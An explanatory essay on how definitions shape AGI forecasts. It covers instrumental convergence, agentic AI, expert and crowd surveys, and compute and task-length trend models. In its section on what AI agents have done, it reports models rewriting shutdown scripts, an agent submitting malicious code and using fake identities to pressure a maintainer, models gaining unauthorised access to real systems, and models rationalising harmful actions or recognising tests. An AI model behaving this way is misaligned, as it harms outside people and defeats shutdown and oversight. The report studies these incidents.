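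MIRI compares a capable but indifferent machine to an invasive species, which can drive a competitor to extinction without hating it. It also imagines someone trapped on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue controls the pieces and a robotic knight can crush people. That person would care much more about which outcomes Deep Blue tends to bring about than about whether it is really "playing chess". Bostrom had written in his book that he defines superintelligence without assuming anything about consciousness, but Searle doesn't mention those passages in his review.

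Russell and MIRI are right that a machine can do serious harm without malice or consciousness, but that doesn't establish how much harm it would do. Knight Capital's program malfunctioned badly for forty-five minutes, but it did nothing to prevent people from turning it off. The worry about advanced AI depends much more on Russell's second problem, that a good enough planner would have reasons to keep itself running.

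### Resources and survival as means to an end

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), an early development of this idea, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", such as a drive to improve themselves. By "drives" he meant tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. An AI with a harmless goal could therefore still behave harmfully.

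Bostrom generalised the argument in 2012 under the name instrumental convergence. He claimed that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain subgoals because these help with many different final goals in many situations. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists his five categories: self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and acquiring resources.

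A robot doesn't need to value its own existence to have a reason to stay on. If its only goal is to fetch coffee, it can't do so after someone has switched it off, so staying on makes success more likely. The same reasoning applies to a robot whose goal is to make paperclips, and a similar argument favors keeping that goal unchanged. If engineers change the goal from making more paperclips to making fewer, there will probably be fewer paperclips, so by its current goal the robot should prevent the change.

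The main objection is that an agent won't always use a means just because it would help. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers often treat as one. The weakest is that power would help agents achieve many different goals. A stronger claim is that many agents will therefore seek power, and the strongest is that they will seek so much of it that humanity permanently loses control of its future. Only the strongest supports a forecast of catastrophe. Thorstad admits that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) applies the same objection to survival. An agent may also value human preferences and well-being, so nobody can predict that it will resist shutdown without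 knowing what else it values and how strongly.

This objection moves the dispute to what AI systems will value. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence doesn't come with any particular final goals, so engineers would have to train AI systems to care about people. Thorstad agrees that training can go wrong in small ways. Engineers rewarded one agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to collect keys when its designers wanted it to open chests. But he thinks such examples come mostly from very simple systems, and that language models understand instructions much better. Using an example from Russell, he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would give every living person tumours to cure cancer faster. It answered that it would not, and gave sensible moral reasons.

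Some researchers have tried to prove instrumental convergence mathematically. The best-known attempt, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, works by counting goals. In a simplified case, an agent can either shut down permanently or go through a door to three rooms and stay in whichever it values most. If a goal randomly assigns different values to shutdown and the three rooms, each of the four is equally likely to be valued most, so three-quarters of such goals favour avoiding shutdown. With 99 rooms, 99% do.

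Thorstad answers with a thought experiment called Dreamland. Engineers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent can only count sheep and can never leave. With nine such states and three rooms, the same count implies that three-quarters (9 ÷ 12) of random goals now favour Dreamland. If that result is believable, engineers have an easy way to make most agents safe. But if any sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting as much the same, the result isn't believable, and counting states was a poor guide to shutdown too. Thorstad adds that an agent acts on the values it has, and that we can learn little about its behaviour from most other arrangements of those values. Companies also train models towards particular behaviour, with mixed success, rather than choosing goals at random.

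In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the instrumental convergence thesis. He shows that power, under several definitions, is at least somewhat useful for most randomly generated goals. But he also proves that we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. For example, either a fortune or an army might give an agent more power, depending on its plans. Tarsney finds that the thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. It is therefore a weaker guide to the coding agents of 2026 than to the superintelligence Bostrom had in mind, and we can learn more about those coding agents by testing them directly.

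### Definitions that require agency

Some forecasters avoid the word "motive" by including agency in their definition of the system they are forecasting. In his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a forecast about systems with three properties. They have advanced capability, meaning that they outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that confers real power today, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans towards objectives, using a model of the world. They are also strategically aware, meaning that this model gives a reasonably accurate picture of what they could achieve by gaining and keeping power over people.

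This definition doesn't require consciousness, full generality, or goals that the system came up with by itself. An AI that was superb at hacking and persuasion but incompetent at law and medicine could satisfy it without being strong AI. A brilliant system with broad knowledge would not satisfy it if it only answered questions and never made or carried out plans.

Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that such systems would be possible and affordable to build by 2070, but this is only the first step of his argument. As Thorstad sets it out, people must also have strong incentives to build them, and systems that share human aims must be much harder to build than ones that merely look attractive to deploy. Some of the badly aligned systems must then seek power over people in high-impact ways, the problem must grow until humanity has lost all power, and that outcome must count as an existential catastrophe.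 The 65% is therefore a timeline forecast for capable planning agents, and it is a mistake to quote it as a forecast of AGI or of disaster.

Anthony Aguirre also makes agency part of his definition, which combines autonomy, generality and intelligence. It requires far more breadth than Carlsmith's. He uses it to set a limit for policy, arguing that people should not build systems that are strong in all three, at least until they know how to control them. He thinks people can get most of the benefits of AI from systems that are strong in one or two.

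It is unclear how much later a forecast should be if strong AI must be an agent. If planning and persistence needed their own scientific breakthrough, the delay could be decades. Tarsney describes an easier route, in which a user types in an objective, a language model breaks it into a plan, and ordinary software carries out the plan and reports the results back to the model. Engineers can add this software to a broad question-answering system in much less time than it took to build the system. The resulting agent may still be unreliable on long tasks, so a forecaster should allow time for it to become reliable. But people will probably try to run the first broadly capable AI as an agent soon after it is built.

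### Capable AI without goals of its own

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed a way to have very capable AI with no such agent. His report *Reframing Superintelligence*, published in 2019 by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes "comprehensive AI services". Each service does a bounded task, such as designing a circuit, translating a contract or developing a new service, with limited time and resources. Together, the services could do everything people want from a superintelligence, including improving AI, though none of them would need long-term goals in the wider world. Drexler's scheme would fulfill a forecast that machines will do all useful tasks, but not a forecast of strong AI, because no single system in the scheme is general and self-motivated.

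*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 paper by the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues, proposes a related system called "Scientist AI". One part would form theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions. The system would attach probabilities to its answers and would not act in the world. One proposed use is to supervise agents. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and other software would block the action if that probability were too high.

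The usual objection is that customers will want agents anyway. A tool that drafts a plan leaves the customer to carry it out, but an agent does the whole job and can replace paid labour. Tarsney expects people to choose increasingly agentic systems for this reason, even though it isn't obvious that intelligence requires agency. The writer Gwern Branwen's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* adds that an agent may beat a passive tool even at the tool's own job, because an AI that can choose its own experiments, data and calculations will often learn faster and answer better.

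A question-answering system is also easy to misuse as an agent. A user can ask it which action would most increase a company's profits, carry out the answer, and then ask again. The AI would be making the plans even though only the user acted on them. The user could still stop at each step, but this is less of a safeguard if the user approves answers without reading them or writes a program to approve them.

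The market has so far favoured agents. With OpenClaw, a popular program that lets a language model operate software and online accounts, anyone can leave a model working by itself. These objections show that someone would have to pay for Drexler's and Bengio's designs, or governments would have to require them, while competitors sold agents, but they don't show that the designs would fail.

### What AI agents have done

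In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether models resist shutdown. It gave them a series of easy maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models rewrote the shutdown script to prevent this, in some runs even after being told to let the shutdown happen. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the test with a clearer instruction that the shutdown took priority over the problems, and the resistance disappeared. Palisade later found that several other models still sometimes interfered despite explicit instructions. A strong tendency to finish tasks would explain these results at least as well as a desire to survive.

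In the most detailed case so far, a model harmed nobody but tried to deceive real people. *Incident Report* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes a cybersecurity exercise that the institute ran in July 2026. AI agents had to find a protected piece of data inside a simulated computer network. The institute deliberately left the internet connected and asked for the companies' cyber safeguards to be turned off, to measure the models' full abilities. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models.

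In ten of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise, for a total of 19 actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%, compared with one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created several fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it judged that the margin between failure and success had been narrow in several cases.

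Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone or told it not to, and UK AISI concluded that it did so to complete the exercise. In a number of runs, the prompt wrongly implied that the exercise had no solution within the rules. That only partly explains the behaviour, because in some runs the agent behaved this way even with the instructions it needed to solve the exercise properly. The institute had given the agent internet access, so it had not broken out of a closed environment.

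One defence of the model is that it thought the maintainer was a character in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the incident without an internet connection. On long tasks, an agent periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and restarted the task. Another program simulated the websites. Separately, they asked the model directly about the same situation.

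With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Yet it continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 additions. (The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it.) When they also added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the other six models in the main comparison also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that an attack would cause real harm. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear mismatch between answers and behaviour.

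These replays weaken Thorstad's argument from GPT-4o's good answer about tumours. He showed that a model can recognise a monstrous plan when someone asks about it. Mythos 5 could often recognise a harmful plan too, but still carried it out when it was working on a task. Thorstad's examples involve far greater harm, and a model might well refuse to carry them out, but its answers to questions are poor evidence that it would.

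Järviniemi and colleagues also identified 15 kinds of bad reason that Mythos 5 gave for treating the maintainer as fictional, all of which favoured continuing. In 90% of its answers, the model cited a file in the project that gives instructions to an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the whole environment was artificial. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive is probably to complete assigned tasks. They suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish, but they lack the information about training to confirm this. Such a motive requires neither consciousness nor hostility, and is close to what Russell described in his reply to Brooks.

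The institute ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios to find out whether the behaviour was limited to one incident. It counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and recorded the main reason the models gave in their written reasoning when they did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
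|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

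The two zeros have different causes. Opus 5.5 held back mostly because an attack would be harmful or against the rules, while GPT-5.5 did so mostly because an attack looked too difficult. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's tendencies might therefore attack.

The newer Claude models look much better in this table, but they also recognised far more often that their behaviour was being tested, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from that. GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of its runs that its tools were returning fabricated results, so its 32% may overstate what it would do to real people. All the scenarios were cybersecurity exercises, where the point is to attack things, so an agent that books travel or edits spreadsheets may behave quite differently.

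In a similar case, an autonomous OpenClaw agent published a personal attack on a volunteer to make him reverse his decision to reject its code for the matplotlib software library (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) also covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but someone had connected it to the internet by mistake.

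Incidents this serious seem to be rare. After the fourth one, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no others as severe. Dividing four by 481 million doesn't give the chance that an agent will misbehave when it has the opportunity, because most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access. Tests that deliberately create the opportunity have also produced reassuring results. In one set of 297 scenarios, where models worked as research agents inside AI companies, UK AISI found that Claude Opus 4.7 never actively continued sabotage. The institute advises caution about this result, partly because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

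## How far do expert and crowd forecasts move when the definition changes?

Forecasters have put the arrival of human-level AI anywhere from the late 2020s to the next century. They are often forecasting different events, such as a program passing four tests or machines becoming able to take over every job. Even two questions with nearly the same meaning got answers 69 years apart in the largest survey of AI researchers. But people who accept the same definition also disagree, sometimes by two decades.

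### What an extra condition does to a forecast

Adding a condition to the definition of strong AI can't make its forecast date earlier, and how much later the date becomes depends on how closely the conditions are linked.

Suppose a forecaster gives the most advanced AI system of 2035 a 70% chance of being general, a 60% chance of being human-level and a 50% chance of being self-motivated. If the three are independent, meaning that learning about one wouldn't change the odds of the others, the chance that the system meets all three conditions and counts as strong AI is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 21%. It could be as high as 50%, if the system is general and human-level whenever it is self-motivated. It could also be zero, because the chances of failing each condition (30%, 40% and 50%) add up to 120%, which is enough for at least one condition to fail in every possible future.

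Neither extreme is likely. The same chips, money and training methods help with all three conditions, which pushes the chance of meeting them all up towards 50%. A law against autonomy in very capable systems would push it down, because the most capable systems would then be the least likely to set their own subgoals.

The links between the conditions also determine how much the forecast changes when one is dropped. If the conditions in this example are independent, dropping self-motivation doubles the chance from 21% to 42% (0.7 × 0.6). If they are linked as closely as possible, dropping it only raises the chance from 50% to 60%. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the probability of each condition and still disagree about how much the definition matters.

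### All tasks or all jobs

Surveys by the research group AI Impacts show how people handle such definitions in practice. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the 2023 survey, which produced the 2047 estimate that Bergmann and Downie cite, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they emailed researchers who had published the year before at six leading AI conferences and journals, offering $50 for taking part. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) responded. Response rates were similar across most groups of researchers, which is some reassurance that the sample wasn't badly skewed.

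Some participants answered a question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others answered one about full automation of labour (FAOL), which arrives when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions included instructions to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being accepted on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

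Each participant gave three points, such as a 10% chance by one year and a 50% chance by another. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, averaged the curves and took the median date from the averaged curve. The 2023 results come from 1,714 participants for HLMI and 774 for FAOL.

| Survey | Median for HLMI | Median for FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
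| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

A job is a bundle of tasks, so once machines can do every task (HLMI), they should be able to do every job (FAOL), or very nearly. FAOL should therefore come no later than HLMI, yet in all three surveys it was forecast to come more than sixty years later. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held much the same beliefs, and the difference must come mainly from how the questions were asked.

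The 2023 results contain a smaller oddity of the same kind. The researchers as a group expected that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a famous set of very hard math problems, later than it would do "every task". Perhaps some doubted that people could solve those problems either.

### Where the 69 years might come from

One explanation is that "task" and "occupation" brought different things to mind. A task sounds small and well specified, like translating a page, while an occupation includes vague responsibilities, such as noticing that a customer is unhappy or deciding what a team should do next.

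The preceding questions probably strengthened this impression. Before the HLMI question, participants gave dates for four tasks from a list of 39 that included writing simple Python code, folding laundry and composing a song that could pass for Taylor Swift's. As a group, they expected all but six of the 39 to be feasible within ten years. Before the FAOL question, participants considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate is likely to give a late date for all jobs. Three of those four occupations involve physical work, while only a few of the 39 tasks do, so people answering about tasks may have thought less about robots.

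Another difference is that only the HLMI question told participants to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". The published forecast for FAOL is 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116, and a straight line between those points gives about 15% by 2047, when HLMI reaches 50%. If a disruption would prevent full automation, the clause explains the whole gap only if 50% multiplied by the chance of no disruption equals 15%, which means that chance is 30%. Researchers would need to think that a major disruption to science before 2047 was about 70% likely. Some may have thought so, but it is hard to believe that the group as a whole did.

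"Full automation of labour" also sounds like a change that has already taken place in the economy. Sarma and colleagues, who reviewed AGI forecasting for the research organisation RAND, write that the FAOL estimate requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey's instructions specify only feasibility. If analysts writing a report on the subject can misread the question this way, some of the busy researchers who took the survey probably did too.

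The survey asked for forecasts in two ways. Half the participants received probabilities and supplied years ("in how many years will there be a 50% chance?"), which AI Impacts calls the fixed-probabilities framing. The other half received years and supplied probabilities ("how likely is it within 20 years?"), the fixed-years framing. A person with a settled view would give consistent answers in either framing, but the median for HLMI was 17 years away in the first and 34 years away in the second, or roughly 2040 and 2057. The headline date of 2047 combines the two. The framing varied in the same way for both questions, so it can't explain the gap between them, but it does show how unsettled the researchers' beliefs were.

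Forecast dates in the next century are especially doubtful. Participants in the fixed-years framing gave no probabilities for anything more than 50 years ahead, so their forecasts beyond that point came entirely from the fitted curve. The FAOL median was 93 years ahead. It has also moved from 2136 to 2164 to 2116, while the HLMI median moved by 14 years in total. The 2116 figure is therefore best read as "probably not this century".

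Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap. I think most of it comes from what people pictured when they read "task" or "occupation", and from the examples they had just seen. A proper test would need to use the same examples before both questions.

Grace and colleagues also asked participants how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. Projecting that rate forward gave a median of 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This suggests the HLMI date better reflects what researchers thought about AI's abilities. The evidence is weak, though, because the last area to reach human level will take longer than the typical one.

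Neither question is quite about strong AI. If HLMI were a single machine that could do every task unaided, it would have to run projects for months, so it would be self-motivated in the sense used here. It would also be better than "roughly human-level". Strong AI should then arrive no later than HLMI. But HLMI could instead consist of thousands of separate specialised machines, as in Drexler's scheme of AI services, and could then arrive without any strong AI.

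In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still called the 2023 survey the most recent large survey of experts. AI Impacts has since begun a fourth wave.

### An older survey and a newer panel

Bostrom and fellow philosopher Vincent Müller surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. They also used the term "high-level machine intelligence", but defined it as a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median estimate was a 50% chance of such a machine by some time between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075.

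Those dates are almost the same as the 2047 of the 2023 survey, but the later definition is much harder to meet. It covers every task instead of most professions, and machines must be better and cheaper than people instead of merely as good. If experts' beliefs had stayed the same over those ten years, the 2023 date should have been later. Either experts had become more optimistic about the technology, or the two surveys reached different kinds of expert.

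A newer source is the standing panel that the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. Its members include AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists. It also includes "superforecasters", who earned the label mostly through unusually accurate predictions in tournaments about world politics. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their answers.

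The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's eighth survey, from April and May 2026. The survey defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th percentile of professional employees on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

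Both dates are easy to misquote because they assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought only 80% likely. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance has to be 62.5%. Experts put the conditional chance at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, some seven years after the headline date. This estimate is approximate because it combines group medians.

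The panel was also predicting its own future opinion, because the institute asked when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. That could be later than when a qualifying system appears. A reader of *Introducing LEAP* (2025) had criticised the institute for reporting a forecast of this kind, about rapid AI progress, as a plain probability, and the institute changed its report. The definition is also in some doubt, since a footnote to the 2026 results describes AGI as outperforming "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The best person in a profession is a much higher standard than the 90th percentile.

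In the same survey, the experts estimated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale. On average, they gave a 24% chance to level 9, which is comparable to agriculture, and 11% to level 10, which is comparable to the rise of humans. Together, that is a 35% chance of a change large enough that people would usually call it transformative AI. The experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 if it arrives this century, which implies an overall chance of only about 20%. Although the 35% comes from averages and the 20% from medians, the comparison suggests that many experts think AI could transform society before it meets the institute's definition of AGI.

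### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus, where anyone can submit and revise forecasts, runs separate questions on "weakly general" and "general" AI. The weaker target doesn't require a robot, but a single system has to pass a text-based Turing test, correctly answer at least 90% of a set of questions about ambiguous pronouns, score at or above the 75th percentile on the SAT math section, and learn to play the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

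Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, set the harder question. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy on another forecasting site, gives the criteria in full:

- The system passes a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to unmask it.
- With suitable robotic equipment, it follows written instructions to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent.
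- It averages at least 90% on a large set of questions from many academic fields, and scores at least 75% in every field.
- It solves at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on its first attempt.

One integrated system must do all of this, so a bundle of four specialised programs wouldn't qualify. The question resolves if someone demonstrates such a system, if its developers make a credible statement that it meets the criteria, or if the question's author and two AI experts decide by majority vote that it does.

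In October 2025, the median dates were August 2027 for weakly general AI and October 2033 for general AI, just over six years apart. In a later Metaculus snapshot, from the second half of 2026, they were September 2027 and November 2030, just over three years apart. The gap roughly halved within about a year because forecasters moved the date for general AI, the harder definition, almost three years earlier. The date for weakly general AI ended up only a month later, although an earlier 2026 snapshot had put it at June 2028. The uncertainty is wide, with the middle half of the general AI forecast running from March 2028 to October 2036.

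Neither question had resolved in the latest snapshot. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported that the crowd once expected weakly general AI, the easier of the two, by January 2026. Missing a median date does not by itself mean the forecast was bad, since a forecaster expects to miss half of such dates. The delay may also have little to do with ability. Someone has to put one system through all four tests and publish the results, and AI companies have little reason to spend time on the test that uses a 1984 video game.

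80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers charity, argues that the harder definition is too strict in requiring a robot to build a model car, since an AI could do most remote office work without that ability. It also argues that the definition is too loose, because a system could pass all four tests without being able to carry out long independent projects or produce new scientific ideas, and so still be unable to do most remote jobs. The second criticism matters more for strong AI. Assembling a kit takes many steps, but the instructions supply them, and nothing else in either question tests whether a system can choose its own subgoals. The Metaculus dates are therefore forecasts of breadth and level, with some manual skill added in the harder version, and strong AI could come later than both.

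### When people use the same definition

The main forecasts, compared below, come from different people and different years, so the definition is only one reason they differ.

| Target | Who answered, and when | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Most professions, as well as a typical person | Four groups of experts, 2012–13 | 2040–2050 |
| Every task, better and more cheaply | AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 |
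| Every occupation, better and more cheaply | AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 |
| Nearly all non-physical work, at the 90th percentile | Expert panel, spring 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| The same | Superforecasters, spring 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Four tests, including a robotic one | Metaculus users, second half of 2026 | November 2030 |
| Four easier tests, no robot | Metaculus users, second half of 2026 | September 2027 |

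A stricter definition can't by itself make a forecast earlier, so when the stricter definition has the earlier date, the forecasters must hold different beliefs. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ran a public survey (*Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*) in which HLMI meant AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, and the median was 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave 2050 for a target that is easier in most respects, since a system may fail a tenth of the tasks in each job and needn't beat the very best people. The institute also sets a cost limit and requires most of the panel to agree, but much of the twenty-year difference must still come from who answered, because people who volunteer for a survey by a group known for short timelines are likely to have short timelines themselves.

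Metaculus's harder question allows a more direct comparison, because several groups have used the same criteria. According to 80,000 Hours, Metaculus users in January 2025 gave general AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027. In 2022, before ChatGPT, a group of 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance by the late 2040s, about twenty years later. New evidence accounts for some of that difference. Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with an excellent record and a strong interest in AI, gave about 28% by 2030 when it answered in 2023. The definition explains none of the gap between these forecasts, but the effects of timing and enthusiasm for AI are hard to separate.

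Researchers also disagree widely within a single survey. In all three AI Impacts waves, respondents with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with first degrees from North America. Individual answers in 2023 ranged from a few years to hundreds of years. Sarma and colleagues find that even people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

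Forecasters who follow AI closely tend to revise their timelines at the same time, but they still predict different dates. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks well-known forecasters who define AGI in roughly the same way, as machines that can do most purely mental work better, faster and more cheaply than people. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. Several then moved them later during 2025, and everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved them earlier again. FutureSearch admits that the definition fits some of them only loosely. But a forecaster who keeps the same definition and changes the date is responding to news about AI or to other forecasters, not to a change in wording.

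Changing the definition moves forecasts most when it changes what people picture, as when a question asks about jobs instead of tasks, or when it adds a requirement from a slower field such as robotics. Among forecasts for the next few decades, who is forecasting seems to matter at least as much, so it is useful to compare how accurate each group has been on questions that are already settled.

People who expected fast progress have recently been more accurate. In 2022, the AI Impacts respondents thought that AI would not write simple Python code until about 2027, but 80,000 Hours notes that it could certainly do so by 2024. In spring 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured a model at 3 hours and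 6 minutes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

This is a good reason to doubt the later dates, but not to adopt the earliest ones. The volunteers in the AI Futures Project's survey were about right on benchmark scores for 2025, but they underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow and overestimated how much public attention AI would get. Predicting when a machine will be able to do everything a person can is a different skill from predicting next year's test scores, and nobody yet has a track record of doing it.

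## What do trend and compute models actually forecast?

Trend and compute models calculate a date from measurements, whereas surveys collect people's beliefs about one. A modeller therefore has to replace "strong AI" with something measurable, such as the computation needed to train a system, the length of the software tasks it can finish, or how much AI speeds up programmers. The model then forecasts when that measure will reach a chosen level. The best-known models of 2026 mostly give dates from 2027 to about 2030 for machines that could take over programming or AI research. Getting from there to a date for strong AI requires further assumptions.

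### Computation and the brain

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, drafted a report that forecast transformative AI from what she called biological anchors. She estimated how many arithmetic operations training a transformative model would take, and when a developer could afford that many.

The first estimate was based on biology. A human brain performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so over the 30 or so years (about 10⁹ seconds) it takes to grow up, it performs about 10²⁴ operations. At the other extreme, engineers might have to repeat the whole of evolution, and Cotra estimated that all our ancestors' nervous systems performed about 10⁴¹ operations. She gave most weight to cases in between, in which engineers train a neural network that uses about as much computation as a brain. The computation needed for training then depends on how long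 the network must act before it gets feedback on how well it did, because slower feedback means more computation for each training example.

For the second step, Cotra projected cheaper chips, more efficient algorithms and bigger budgets. Suppose that every year these together double the useful computation a developer can afford. If the target requires a million times more than a developer can afford now, it is 20 doublings, or 20 years, away. Making the target ten times larger adds 3.3 years, but the lifetime and evolution figures differ by a factor of 10^17, so choosing between them moves the date by 56 years. Cotra spread her probability across the anchors and got a median of about 2050, which she moved to about 2040 in 2022.

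Critics objected that having enough computation doesn't tell anyone how to build a mind, so the true date could be much later than forecast. But forecasts based on the brain could also be too late, because AI may need less computation than a brain does. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra compared a ten-year-old's brain, at 10¹⁵ operations a second, with a frontier model that uses perhaps 4 × 10¹¹ operations for each token (a word or part of a word). Even at five tokens a second, the model uses about 500 times less computation than the brain. Anthropic's Fable finished a *Pokémon* game in about 50 hours in June 2026, not far from the time a child would need, so by this measure it learned the game more efficiently. The comparison leaves out the huge amount of computation used to train Fable beforehand.

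### Task length as a yardstick

METR's time horizons measure what AI systems can do, instead of what it costs to train them. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it should succeed half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

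P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

where *t* is the time a person takes, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is exactly one half.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long a task would take a person, and the AI usually finishes several times faster. The chance of success varies between tasks of similar length, so it isn't 50% on every 12-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them at once.

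According to the newsletter Understanding AI, models' time horizons grew from 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT, to 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

Anyone can extend the trend with a logarithm:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂(target length ÷ present horizon)

If a 12-hour horizon doubles every four months, it reaches a month of work (about 167 hours) after 3.8 doublings, or about 15 months. It reaches a working year of 2,000 hours after 7.4 doublings, or about 30 months. Counting from the release of Opus 4.6, these dates are May 2027 and July 2028.

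The doubling time matters a great deal. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives different values depending on how far back the trend starts.

| Trend since | Doubling time | One-month task | One-year task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | February 2028 | January 2030 |
| 2023 | 131 days | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 2024 | 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |

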